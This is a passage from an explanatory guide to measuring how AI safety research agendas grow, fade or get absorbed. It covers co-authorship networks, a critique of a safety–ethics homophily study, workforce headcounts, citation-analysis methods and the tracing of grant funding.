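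Retention is the share of one year's authors who publish on the agenda again within a fixed time. If 32 of the 80 people who published in 2021 did so again by the end of 2023, two-year retention is 40%. The follow-up time should be the same for every starting year. In Roytburg and Miller's collection of safety and ethics papers, 16,126 of 20,690 authors (78%) had only one paper, but anyone whose first paper appeared in 2025 had little time to publish another.

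The largest connected group, or largest component, is the biggest set of authors in which anyone can reach anyone else by following coauthorship links. Analysts usually give its size as a share of all authors. Researchers have found that this share rose suddenly as some other sciences became established. In a small agenda, though, a sudden rise may mean very little, because one paper can cause it. If 100 authors include separate groups of 35 and 25, one paper coauthored by a member of each raises the largest group's share from 35% to 60%.

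The table gives the pattern to expect from each outcome.

| Measure | Emergence | Absorption | Fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers | Rising number, many from outside the founders' institutions | Many people adopt the methods, but few join the original group | Number falls early, often before the paper count |
| Retention | Enough newcomers return to sustain growth | Original members keep using the methods in papers without the agenda's name | Original members stop using the methods |
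| Largest group | Separate teams become connected | The group around the name shrinks while its members' links to the mainstream increase | The group shrinks or breaks apart |
| Overlap with mainstream authors | May rise as recruits arrive | High among people who use the methods | May also rise, as members move to unrelated topics |

An analyst who measured only author overlap with the mainstream could mistake an agenda that had faded for one that had been absorbed. If everyone working on an agenda takes a job training commercial models, their names will appear on mainstream papers whether or not they brought any of their ideas.

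### How separate safety and ethics researchers are

Roytburg and Miller used these methods to measure the distance between the AI safety and AI ethics communities. Their paper, *Mind the Gap!*, covers 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. They selected the papers with keywords and a language model, then labelled them by keywords alone. A paper that matched only safety terms was pure safety, one that matched only ethics terms was pure ethics, and one that matched both was mixed. They combined the scores of each author's papers in the same way, so a pure author has no paper with a term from the other list.

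| | Pure safety | Pure ethics | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 | 6,442 |
| All authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 | 20,690 |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 4,564 |

Their author network includes only the 4,564 people with at least two papers, because the full network was too sparse to analyse. The length of a link is 1 divided by the number of papers the two authors share, which puts frequent collaborators close together. They also built a network of papers linked by shared authors.

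Homophily, the fraction of links that join members of the same group, was 83.1% in the author network. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% led to another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%. Overall homophily in the paper network was lower, at 71.2%. Roytburg and Miller think a few people who work on both safety and ethics make the literature look more integrated than its authors are. When they removed the 400 most connected authors, homophily among the rest rose to 90.7%.

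Roytburg and Miller compared these results with two null models, which are randomised versions of the data that show what chance would produce. One shuffled the safety and ethics labels among authors without changing the network, and the other rewired the links at random while keeping each author's number of links. Homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either model, and they conclude that a structural schism divides the two fields.

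That conclusion is too strong. The table above shows that 51% of the authors in the network are mixed, so about half of those who published more than once had used both vocabularies. If authors chose every paper's topic at random, 59% of those with two papers and 81% of those with three would be mixed. If they never changed sides, only the occasional mixed paper would make them mixed, and the figures would be 18% and 26%. The observed 51% falls between these extremes, so researchers do specialize, but many also cross over.

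### What the homophily figure measures

The 83.1% also can't mean quite what *Mind the Gap!* says it means, that four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. About one link in six runs between the two sides, but under the published rules, an exclusively safety author and an exclusively ethics author can never have written a paper together. Their joint paper would count towards both authors' scores, so whichever terms it matched, at least one of them would no longer be exclusive. The two sides must therefore include some authors who have worked on both safety and ethics.

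Roytburg and Miller probably assigned mixed authors to whichever side they were closer to. The figures support this. With homophily of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, there are 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 links between the sides. Overall homophily is then (277 + 214) ÷ (277 + 214 + 100), or 83.1%. This matches the reported figure, so the two sides account for all the links, with no third group.

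Co-authors tend to get the same label simply because they share papers, which could explain at least part of the large gap between the observed homophily and the roughly 51% that shuffled labels would give with two groups of these sizes. If every author has three papers, each pair of co-authors shares one, and a coin toss decides whether each paper is about safety or ethics, an author gets the shared paper's label when at least one of their other two papers matches it. This has a probability of 3/4, so two co-authors have the same label (3/4)² + (1/4)² = 62.5% of the time, even though nobody prefers their own side. Pairs who share two papers have the same label 75% of the time.

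Shuffling authors' labels removes this effect from the baseline but leaves it in the observed figure. A fairer test would shuffle the papers' labels and then recompute each author's side. Homophily might still be well above that baseline, but the published results can't show by how much.

### Who connects the two sides

The claim that the safety and ethics fields depend on a few brokers is based on co-authorship. For each pair of safety and ethics researchers, Roytburg and Miller found the shortest chain of co-authors connecting them, then counted how many of these chains ran through the most connected people.

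| Share of safety–ethics paths | Observed | Labels shuffled | Links rewired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| Through the top 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| Through the top 5%, after removing 200 authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The top 1%, about 46 people, carry 58.0% of the paths between safety and ethics. They would carry 52.9% of the paths between any two groups of the same size chosen at random from this network. Only about 5 of the 58 percentage points are therefore specific to the divide. The rest arises because a few prolific researchers connect almost everyone, including safety researchers to one another. (The abstract of *Mind the Gap!* attributes the top 5% result to papers, but the results count authors.)

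Roytburg and Miller also argue that these connections are fragile, because the share carried by the top 1% of authors drops to zero after they remove 100 authors. It also drops to zero in both null models, which is unsurprising because 100 is more than twice the number of authors in the top 1%. They write that connectivity falls much faster than in the null models, but in their table the share carried by the top 5% fell by 37 percentage points in the real network, 39 with shuffled labels and 59 with rewired links, so the real network held up at least as well.

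Mistaken identities also distort the network most when they involve highly connected authors. The methods section of *Mind the Gap!* doesn't describe a step for separating people with the same name. If a safety researcher and an ethics researcher are both named Wei Zhang and are counted as one person, the network will wrongly show a single author who connects the two fields.

### How many steps apart

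The last test asks how many pairs of researchers can reach each other through a limited number of co-authorship links.

| Maximum steps | Safety–safety pairs | Ethics–ethics pairs | Safety–ethics pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are connected, significantly fewer than the 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. But an ethics researcher is more likely to be within five steps of a safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. Ethics authors seem to work in smaller, more scattered groups, which makes any pair that includes one less likely to be connected. At seven steps, the gap between safety–ethics pairs and the average for pairs on the same side is one percentage point and no longer significant.

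The baseline of 21.5% is also puzzling. Shuffling labels doesn't change who is connected to whom, so the expected figure for safety–ethics pairs should equal the average over all pairs. Weighting the five-step figures by the numbers of pure safety and pure ethics authors gives only 18.6%. The shuffle would produce a higher baseline if it also moved labels onto mixed authors, who probably have more papers and more links. In that case, most of the apparent shortfall would reflect how well connected mixed authors are, and the divide itself would account for closer to 2 percentage points than 5.

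### The case for a divide

The network still shows good evidence of some separation. Direct collaboration matters more than long chains of acquaintances, and at three steps safety–ethics pairs are the least connected. Weighted distances also show a gap, with 80% of safety–safety pairs within a distance of 6.0 and the same proportion of safety–ethics pairs connected only by longer paths. Removing the 400 best-connected authors, 9% of the network, cuts the proportion of links that cross the divide from about 17% to 9%, so these authors provide a disproportionate share of the direct contact.

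Errors in the labels could also hide part of the divide. "Testing" and "validation" are on the safety list, so an ethics researcher who mentions validating a survey in one abstract is counted as a mixed author. If many of the 2,328 mixed authors were labelled that way because of such words, the two communities are further apart than they appear in the table. Reading the papers of 100 randomly chosen mixed authors would largely settle how common such errors are.

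Roytburg and Miller acknowledge several limits. Their sample of conference papers leaves out journals, company reports, preprints and everything before 2020. Defining the two fields differently might give different numbers. Requiring two papers per author makes the results less representative of newcomers, and co-authorship doesn't capture influence between people who never write together.

Textual evidence suggests that AI ethics and AI safety may be getting closer. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,770 papers from two ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers, most of them from the publication lists of 35 research organizations and some individual researchers. The ethics papers emphasized injustice and discrimination, while the safety papers emphasized technical failures, but both fields worked on interpretability, unreliable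 benchmarks and weak governance. The wording of titles and abstracts grew more alike over time, mainly because safety papers came to resemble ethics papers.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may account for some of the recent convergence by making scientific prose more uniform. They also chose not to study how the communities might connect. Two groups can take up the same problems without working together, so the convergence they found is compatible with a separation in co-authorship. But it makes it harder to infer from the co-authorship network alone that the fields are diverging intellectually. On the present evidence, safety and ethics researchers moderately prefer collaborators from their own field, and a large minority or even a majority of regular authors have worked across the two fields.

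### Counting staff

Author lists leave out people who don't publish and include people who wrote one safety paper but spent their careers on something else. Headcounts are meant to measure the workforce directly, usually in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two people working half-time count as one.

In a count posted on two web forums in September 2025, the compiler estimated that AI safety had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. The same compiler's 2022 estimates were 300 technical and 100 non-technical. For the new count, the compiler found organizations through web searches and an AI research tool, then made an informed guess at each one's staff numbers from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

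Readers objected that this measures how many people work at organizations known for AI safety rather than how many work on AI safety. It missed university researchers who don't use the label, Chinese institutes and, one reader thought, dozens of other organizations. It also overcounted some staff, since one organization appeared twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence was listed with 25 full-time-equivalent staff, but a researcher there thought perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant.

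The growth rate is less reliable than the total. The compiler fitted an exponential curve to the number of technical staff and got growth of 21% a year, but had assumed that every organization always had as many staff as it did in 2025. The compiler therefore counted 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in every year since its founding in 2010. If the team had grown steadily from one person, it would have had about 11 in 2015.

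The method gave about 50 people doing this research in 2015, but one reader who was in the field then remembered at most 30, and the compiler agreed that 50 was too high. Starting from 30 raises average growth to 2025 from about 28% to 35% a year. Another reader compared the 21% growth rate with a guess of 30–40% for research on AI capabilities and inferred that safety was growing more slowly, but the data are too weak to support that comparison.

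It is also doubtful that growth is exponential. A reader thought the curves were beginning to flatten, and the compiler replied that 2025 wasn't over. The list's founding dates through 2024 avoid that problem. Without the duplicate, the list has 16 technical organizations founded by 2020, then 9 founded in 2021, 14 in 2022, 10 in 2023 and 15 in 2024. That is about 12 a year with no clear acceleration, and the yearly increase in the cumulative number of organizations fell from 56% in 2021 to 31% in 2024. A straight line fits these four years about as well as an exponential. But the newest organizations are the hardest to find, so later additions to the list could change these figures. Founding dates also don't show how fast existing teams were hiring.

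### Staff by agenda

A total for the whole field is of little use for tracing how a single agenda develops. The September 2025 list gives each organization one category, so it counts all 40 of Anthropic's safety researchers under interpretability. By that count, 122 FTEs worked on interpretability and only 8 on agent foundations. The agent foundations figure excludes MIRI, whose entry in that category is marked as closed in 2024.

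*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates staff for individual agendas, mostly in broad ranges. Its writers say that they aren't specialists in most of the topics and spent only about two hours on each entry. It gives 30 to 60 full-time equivalents for pragmatic interpretability, which applies simple interpretability tools to practical safety problems, and "100+" for safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests while a model is in use. The names listed under pragmatic interpretability include the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, so counting names wouldn't show how much time people spend on the agenda.

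Ranges this wide can hide large changes in staffing. The 2024 *Shallow Review* listed one theoretical agenda at 1 to 10 FTEs, and a commenter put the true figure at about 2. The agenda could have shrunk from 10 FTEs to 2, or grown from 2 to 10, without leaving the range. The review listed evaluations of AI systems at "100+", and that number of people could double without changing the entry. Adding agendas together would also count some people more than once, because the same person can appear under several.

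How an agenda is defined can affect its headcount more than any counting error. The 2025 review lists more than 500 FTEs under "iterative alignment", which means adjusting a model's behaviour after its initial training. Most AI companies do this as part of making a product. That category alone has nearly as many people as the September 2025 count found in all of technical AI safety. Using the first figure for one year and the second for another would suggest a collapse or boom that never happened.

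### Headcounts in 2026

The newest figures cover only part of the field. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that about 373 people worked on safety at four leading AI companies in March 2026, or 3.4% of more than 11,000 employees. That included two or three people at xAI and around 200 at OpenAI. The September 2025 list put OpenAI's safety staff at 25 FTEs, 15 technical and 10 in governance. That number is very unlikely to have grown eightfold in six months, so most of the difference must come from how the two sources define safety staff.

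A review of hiring in the field, compiled in late April 2026, still had no reliable headcount for the year. It estimated that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026, about twice the whole workforce in the September 2025 count. MATS, one of the best-known fellowship programmes, reports that 80% of its pre-2025 participants went on to work on AI safety. If every programme had the same rate, the 2026 fellows would add at least 1,600 people to the field.

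Several explanations could reconcile these numbers. Other programmes may retain far fewer people than MATS, some fellows may complete more than one programme or already have safety jobs, and the 2025 count may have missed much of the field. An analyst could tell these explanations apart by removing duplicate names from the published lists of one year's fellows and checking where each person works two years later.

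## Reading citation patterns

Author lists and headcounts record who works on an agenda. An analyst needs citations to find out whose ideas those people build on and whether outsiders build on theirs.

### Three kinds of link

A direct citation links a paper to a work in its reference list. Co-citation links two papers when a later paper cites both, and each additional paper that cites both strengthens the link. Bibliographic coupling links two papers that cite the same earlier work, and its strength is the number of references they share. According to *Creativity in Science and the Link to Cited References* (2018), coupling dates from 1956 and became popular through Kessler's work in 1963, and Small introduced co-citation in 1973.

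Suppose P (2016) and Q (2017) are established papers, and R, S and T belong to a new direction. R and S appear in 2023, and each cites P and Q. T appears in 2024 and cites Q and R.

| Kind of link | Linked pairs at the end of 2023 | Pairs added in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct citation | R–P, R–Q, S–P, S–Q | T–Q, T–R |
| Co-citation | P–Q (strength 2) | Q–R (1) |
| Bibliographic coupling | R–S (2) | R–T (1), S–T (1) |

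Bibliographic coupling links R and S as soon as they appear. Co-citation at first links only the two old papers, P and Q, and a year later it still leaves out S because nobody has cited it. Direct citation links R and S only through P and Q.

*Multiplex coupling* (2026) gives a compact way to compute coupling and co-citation strengths. Let M be a matrix with a row for each citing paper, a column for each cited paper, and a 1 wherever the row's paper cites the column's. MMᵀ contains the coupling strengths and MᵀM the co-citation strengths. The rows for R and S both have a 1 under P and Q, so their dot product, which is their coupling strength, is 1 + 1 = 2.

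Co-cited works form a field's intellectual base, the older literature its authors rely on, while bibliographic coupling groups the papers that cite this literature into research fronts.

*Quantifying the changing role of past publications* (2016) points out that a coupling link never changes, because reference lists are fixed at publication. A field that researchers abandon drops out of a co-citation network gradually but stays in a coupling network unchanged. To track a decline with coupling, an analyst therefore has to build a separate network for each period, using only papers published in that period.

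### Which links reveal a new direction first

Glänzel (2012) argued in *Bibliometric methods for detecting and analysing emerging research topics* that co-citation may be too slow to detect new topics, because it only works once papers are highly cited. Bibliographic coupling works as soon as a database indexes the papers.

*Comparative study on methods of detecting research fronts* (Shibata, Kajikawa and colleagues, 2009) tested all three kinds of link on gallium nitride, complex networks and carbon nanotubes. Direct citation found large, young clusters earliest, and co-citation did worst. But all three fields were active research areas, so the test can't show how often each method would wrongly flag a topic that never developed.

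The choice between coupling and direct citation depends partly on the size of the collection. *Granularity of algorithmically constructed publication-level classifications of research publications* (2018) used direct citation because earlier work had found it most accurate for large collections over long periods. It noted that coupling might be preferable for small or medium collections. Its database had about 600 million direct citations and roughly 100 billion coupling links. A young agenda with 30 papers may have too few direct citations between them to form a cluster, so coupling is the better first choice for most AI safety agendas.

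Coupling can produce false links, because two language-model papers may share references that nearly every language-model paper cites. One correction is to divide the weight of each shared reference by the number of papers that cite it. A reference with 10 citing papers then counts 500 times as much as one with 5,000.

Co-citation is still useful for finding older work. *Seed-based information retrieval in networks of research publications* (2024) measured how well each kind of link could recover the papers in systematic reviews from a few known ones. Co-citation did better than coupling or direct citation, and combining all three worked best. Papers in a systematic review have usually had time to collect citations, which removes co-citation's main weakness.

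Glänzel suggests comparing clusters from two periods for any of three signs of an emerging topic: an existing cluster grows exceptionally fast, a new cluster appears with roots in older ones, or an existing cluster changes its subject. He also expects an emerging topic to keep strong links to its parent fields. This criterion suits agendas that began within machine learning, but it could exclude agent foundations, which began outside machine learning.

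### Measuring how inward an agenda is

The external–internal index, or E–I index, measures how far a group's links stay within the group. *Are we always in strife?* (2022), a study of polarization on Twitter, gives the formula:

E–I index = (E − I) ÷ (E + I)

For citations, I is the number of references from an agenda's papers to other papers on the same agenda, and E is the number of references to papers outside it. The index runs from −1, when every reference is internal, to +1, when every reference is external.

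Suppose an agenda's papers contain 1,000 references, of which 400 are internal and 600 external. The index is (600 − 400) ÷ 1,000 = +0.2, so the agenda appears slightly outward-looking. But if the agenda makes up only 2% of the papers available to cite, random citation would give 20 internal references and 980 external ones, for an index of +0.96. Internal references are therefore 20 times as common as chance would predict.

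The expected index is 1 − 2s, where s is the group's share of the papers available to cite. For a group with 80% of the literature, it is −0.6. If that group's actual index is −0.4, its authors cite outsiders more often than they would by chance, even though most of their references are internal.

*Communication network dynamics in a large organizational hierarchy* (Josephs, Peng and Crawford, 2022) reports e-mail rates at Microsoft that show how strong the effect of group size can be. On average, 9.1% of pairs within a team exchanged e-mail in a month, compared with 0.2% of pairs from different teams. At those rates, someone in a team of 2,000 at a company of 200,000 would have about 182 contacts inside the team and 396 outside it. The index would be +0.37, even though a given teammate would be 45 times as likely to be a contact as a given outsider.

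Growth alone can therefore make an agenda seem to turn inward. If authors are always ten times as likely to cite a paper on their agenda as one outside it, the index is +0.82 when the agenda has 1% of the literature and −0.05 when it has 10%. A ratio that corrects for size stays at 10 in both cases:

(I ÷ E) ÷ (s ÷ (1 − s))

To look for absorption, the analyst should also calculate the index for citations the agenda receives, where E is the number of citations from papers outside it. This index should move towards its expected value as outside researchers adopt the agenda's methods.

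### Comparing papers of different ages

Old papers have had longer to collect citations, and some fields have longer reference lists than others. A normalised citation count corrects for both:

Normalised count = a paper's citations ÷ average citations of papers from the same field and year

A paper's normalized citation score is its citation count divided by the average for its field and year. A 2018 paper with 60 citations scores 1.5 if that average is 40, and a 2023 paper with 20 citations scores 2.5 if the average is 8. The newer paper has done better for its age despite having a third as many citations.

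Whether papers are cited more than average depends on the comparison group. Glänzel divides the citations papers receive in a three-year window by the average for the journals that published them. Chinese papers on nano-pollution averaged 2.15 citations, almost the same as the topic's overall average of 2.18, but 8% below the 2.35 expected from their journals. Likewise, an interpretability paper could be cited more than the average computer science paper but less than the average machine learning paper.

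### Citation clusters for three safety topics

The eight citation clusters that Toner and Acharya selected contain 15,197 papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning. All three topics grew in the second half of the 2010s, but they differed in how suddenly they grew, where the work took place and which papers their authors cited most.

| Topic | Papers in its clusters | Growth | Countries | Most-cited work |
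|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 6,154 | Almost none before 2014, rapid from about 2017 | United States first; rapid growth there and in China from 2018 to 2020 | Two papers from 2014 and 2015 on inputs designed to fool a model |
| Interpretability | 5,004 | Rapid in the late 2010s | United States first, European Union close behind, China far behind | A 2014 paper on visualizing image-recognition networks |
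| Reward learning | 4,039 | Steadier, with more early work | United States first, European Union second, China third | A 2009 survey of robots that learn from demonstrations |

Toner and Acharya suggest that Europe's strength in interpretability may be partly due to its 2016 privacy law, which prompted debate over whether people have a right to an explanation of automated decisions. Their data would look the same if European universities had favoured the topic for other reasons, so they can't test this explanation.

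The most-cited works all came out before "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set out a technical agenda in 2016. The next two most-cited works on reward learning date from 2004 and 2000. Rankings by total citations favor older papers, but these lists still suggest that the three topics grew out of existing research in machine learning and robotics. Toner and Acharya had the same impression of reward learning, where much of the work seemed to aim at goals such as making robots more responsive to individual users. Growth in these clusters is therefore weak evidence that the AI safety movement was gaining recruits. It would be better evidence if a rising share of new papers in the clusters cited work by the safety community.

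The eight safety clusters were also a small part of AI research, with about 0.8% of the more than 1.9 million papers that Toner and Acharya found in clusters where most papers were about AI. One cluster, almost entirely about inputs designed to fool a model, held 72% of the robustness papers. Toner and Acharya wondered whether the prestige of that problem had drawn researchers away from related problems.

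Another search of the same map, with different keywords, found about twice as many papers. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* describes how Toney and Probasco searched for research on trustworthy AI using terms from a US government framework for managing AI risk. They chose 18 clusters in which at least a quarter of the articles matched those terms. These clusters contained 29,858 articles over five years. ETO notes that its classifier found a similar number of AI safety articles, about 30,000, but the definitions only partly overlap, so the similar totals don't mean that the two methods found the same papers.

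### How often other papers cite safety research

ETO reports that the average AI safety article from 2018 to 2023 had 28 citations, compared with 16 for the average AI article. In ETO's earlier edition, which covered 2017 to 2022, the averages were 33 and 16.

These averages are not normalised by year or subfield, so they don't show that safety work is more influential than similar work on other subjects. The typical AI article applies existing methods in another area, while Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford produce the most safety articles. A fairer comparison would match each safety article with non-safety articles from the same venue and year.

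A small number of highly cited articles could also account for the whole difference. Twelve extra citations for each of 45,000 articles comes to 540,000, the same total as 6,000 extra citations for each of 90 articles. Toner and Acharya found a robustness paper with more than 6,000 citations, although it was published before the period ETO covers. Comparing medians would show whether the typical safety article is also cited more.

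ETO's broad definition makes the figure even harder to apply to the safety community, because it includes popular subjects such as robustness and explainability. A narrower definition, such as Silva and Oduro's, leaves out much of that work. For example, a quarter of ETO's articles might meet a narrow definition and average 16 citations, no more than AI as a whole, while the other three-quarters average 32 and raise the overall figure.

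The fall from 33 to 28 doesn't show that interest was waning, because the later edition dropped 2017, whose articles had had the most time to collect citations, and added many articles from 2023. ETO's underlying data may also have changed between editions.

Comparisons within each edition are more stable. ETO defines top-cited articles as the most-cited 10% from each publication year, so older articles don't benefit from having had more time to collect citations. Articles with American authors made up 40% of all safety articles and 58% of top-cited ones in the earlier edition, then 30% and 44% in the later one. Both shares fell, but the ratio between them hardly changed, from 1.45 to 1.47. Articles with Chinese authors made up 12% of all safety articles and 18% of top-cited ones in the later edition, a ratio of 1.5, so they were about as over-represented among top-cited articles as those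 with American authors.

### Why a citation may not mean influence

A paper published last year may have no citations because nobody has yet finished the work that will cite it, so an analyst comparing agendas should count the citations each agenda's papers received within the same number of years after publication.

Forum posts are a particular problem for citation analysis in AI safety. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left blog posts out of their map of 3,550 ethics and safety papers because posts usually lack useful metadata, which also makes them hard to track in citation databases. If an agenda's founding text is a post, hundreds of papers may cite it without raising any citation count. Searching reference lists for the forums' web addresses would recover many of these references.

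Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh built their map from the wording of titles and abstracts, so it can't show who cites whom. But they warn that when communities share venues without engaging with each other, one may rediscover the other's concepts without citing them. Their published dataset could help test this if an analyst added the reference lists, found pairs of ethics and safety papers with very similar abstracts, and checked how often the later paper cites the earlier one or shares its references.

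Authors also cite work they reject or barely use. In the cluster on AI risk that Toner and Acharya described separately, the most-cited work by far was Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity is Near*, which many AI researchers are sceptical of. Toner and Acharya suspect that many authors cite another book in the cluster, Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*, only for Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks such as perception are harder for machines than abstract thought. Reading a sample of the sentences that contain the citations would separate actual use from criticism and token mentions.

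Self-citation can keep a fading agenda's citation count high. If the last five researchers working on it write ten papers a year, and each paper cites 15 of the group's earlier ones, the agenda receives 150 citations a year even if no one else cites it. These citations may be legitimate, since researchers build on their own results, but they don't show whether the agenda is spreading. Analysts usually correct for this by counting citations twice, with and without those where the citing and cited papers share an author.

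### When success looks like decline

An idea can become so familiar that authors stop citing its source. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". Few papers on general relativity, for example, cite Einstein's 1915 article.

Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, measured how common hidden citations are in physics. They analysed the text around citations in a large collection of papers to find phrases that almost always refer to one topic, then identified that topic's founding papers. A paper that uses the phrase but cites none of the founding papers contains a hidden citation. They found 343 topics with hidden citations, and the founding papers had on average about as many hidden citations as ordinary ones. The 1981 paper on cosmological inflation had 8.8 times as many hidden citations as ordinary ones.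 They treat the figures for individual papers as provisional because their method works on topics.

The chance that a paper naming a topic also cites its source fell by about 20% over 20 years. This chance was lower for topics that more papers mentioned, but it had almost no relation to how many citations the source had. Some of the missing credit went to textbooks, reviews and later applications. For three of the four topics the study examined closely, about 60% of hidden citations, in which a paper names a topic without citing its source, came from papers that cited another paper that cited the source. The study found similar patterns in computer science, even for a subject as recent as deep reinforcement learning.

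For a method with a distinctive name, citations of the source are roughly the product of two numbers:

Citations ≈ papers that name the method × share of those papers that cite the source

In the following invented example, citations halve for both agendas.

| | Absorbed, year 1 | Absorbed, year 10 | Fading, year 1 | Fading, year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that name the method | 500 | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
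| Share that cite the source | 80% | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| Citations of the source | 400 | 200 | 400 | 200 |

Searching the full texts for the method's name distinguishes the two cases, because the number of papers that name it doubles in one and halves in the other. The analyst should also divide this number by the total number of papers in the field, since a fading method can still gain mentions when the field is growing fast.

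Anyone who attributes a rapid drop in an agenda's citations to obliteration, and so to success, should show that mentions of its method held up. The average effect that Meng and colleagues measured is much weaker than the one in the table. If citations of a source halve while the share of papers citing it, among those that name the method, falls by only 20%, the number of papers naming the method must have fallen by 37.5%.

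Searching only for the founders' wording would miss most users of an idea. For 78.8% of the founding papers in physics, the phrase that came to stand for the idea did not appear in the title or abstract, probably because other researchers coined it later. Reward modeling continued under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, so a search for the older name alone would miss papers that use only the newer one. The analyst should collect names from recent papers and textbooks, discard any that have other meanings, and read a sample of matches to check that authors use the method rather than just mention it. This search will still miss uses of a technique so routine that nobody names it.

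### Citations or co-authorship

Roytburg and Miller preferred co-authorship to citations for their study of safety and ethics, partly because they consider citations noisier and think their direction complicates measures of separation. AI papers also have many authors, an average of 3.2 in Roytburg and Miller's collection, so co-authorship provides plenty of links.

Roytburg and Miller accept that researchers can learn from people they never work with. They describe their result as a measure of social and institutional separation, which can exist alongside a steady exchange of ideas.

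Citations can also show which way ideas move between research areas. If safety papers cite ethics papers 300 times and ethics papers cite safety papers 50 times, ideas are probably moving mostly from ethics to safety. Co-authorship can't show this imbalance, because a joint paper links its authors equally.

Applying both measures to the same papers would show how much of the divide is social. Roytburg and Miller's homophily of 83.1%, which their way of labelling authors probably inflates, corresponds to an E–I index of 1 − 2 × 0.831 = −0.66. Their collection has nearly equal numbers of pure safety and pure ethics papers, so random citing between them would give an index close to 0. If the citation index were also close to 0, the two communities would be reading each other's work but mostly writing separately. If it were near −0.66, the separation would extend to the ideas they use.

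## Tracing the money

Researchers usually need money before they can publish, so a new agenda can appear in grant records before it appears in papers or citations. Grant records also show whose decisions an agenda depends on. But they mostly list money promised to organizations, so an analyst has to estimate how much was spent each year on a particular line of research.

### The main funders and their records

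Coefficient Giving, renamed from Open Philanthropy in November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Large grants can take months to appear in its public grants database. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest from a platform for public grant proposals, found about $287 million for 2026 in the two relevant parts of the database as of mid-October, but Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $352 million in August alone.

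The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grants for Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and in 2026 also did so for Moskovitz. It publishes its recommendations by organization.

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) began making small grants in 2017, many of them to individuals. Its median AI safety grant was about $25,000, a tenth of Open Philanthropy's. According to *Closing the LTFF*, its managers stepped back in 2026 and decided to close it. Its successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started at once but has a narrower scope, and biosecurity and nuclear projects are eligible only where they involve AI (*EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*). An analyst who combines the two funds' records should therefore remove the LTFF's grants unrelated to AI. The LTFF's giving fell from $5–6 million a year through 2024 to $1.2 million in 2025, while the field's total funding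 rose steeply.

Public money comes from science agencies such as the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and from government institutes, which pay both their own staff and outside researchers. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* lists $159 million for the UK's AI Security Institute, $74 million for the British research agency ARIA, $36.5 million for Canada, $20 million for the NSF and $19.7 million for Australia.

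In August 2026, Manifund launched Trace, a database that merges many of these records. *Announcing Trace* reported more than 4,500 grants worth $2.8 billion. By November, the database had more than 4,900 grants worth $3.5 billion. Trace is a good starting point because anyone can download the data, but its total for 2025 may change from month to month, so an analyst should keep a dated copy. Manifund (2026) warns in the documentation that software assigned most of the cause labels and that totals for funders who don't report their giving are guesses.

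### Building a series for one agenda

Once the records are in one list, the analyst has to correct for money counted twice. The NSF announced $20 million for AI safety research over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of it came from Open Philanthropy, so adding both funders' totals would overstate the sum by $5 million. Recipients' announcements cause the same problem. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments to the research non-profit from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and SFF, among others, and those funders' records may already include the same grants.

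When money passes through an intermediate fund, it is best to delete the transfer to the fund and keep the final grant, which shows who did the research and when they were paid. The opposite choice is better for measuring how many donors an agenda depends on, because the transfer shows where the money came from.

The analyst then spreads each grant evenly over its term. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Together these commitments come to $138 million, but only about $58 million of that falls in the first year.

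Finally, the analyst assigns the money to agendas. This is easy if a grant names a project, but much of the money is general support for organizations that work on several topics. One solution is to calculate a range. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counted $28.2 million for organizations that clearly worked mainly on AI, and $30.6 million after adding the full grants of organizations that did some AI work. It used the midpoint as a best guess. The range is narrow because most SFF grantees work on AI. It would be much wider for a single agenda, since few organizations work only on interpretability or only on oversight.

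This invented example applies all these steps. In year 1, a donor gives an institute $6 million for three years and a regranting fund $1 million. The institute spends roughly half its money on the agenda. In year 2, the regranting fund gives researchers $0.8 million for that year's work on the agenda, and a second donor gives a university $2 million for two years of work on it.

| $ million | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
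|---|---|---|---|
| Every record, in the year of the award | 7.0 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Corrected series | 1.0 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Lowest: none of the institute's money | 0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Highest: all of the institute's money | 2.0 | 3.8 | 3.0 |

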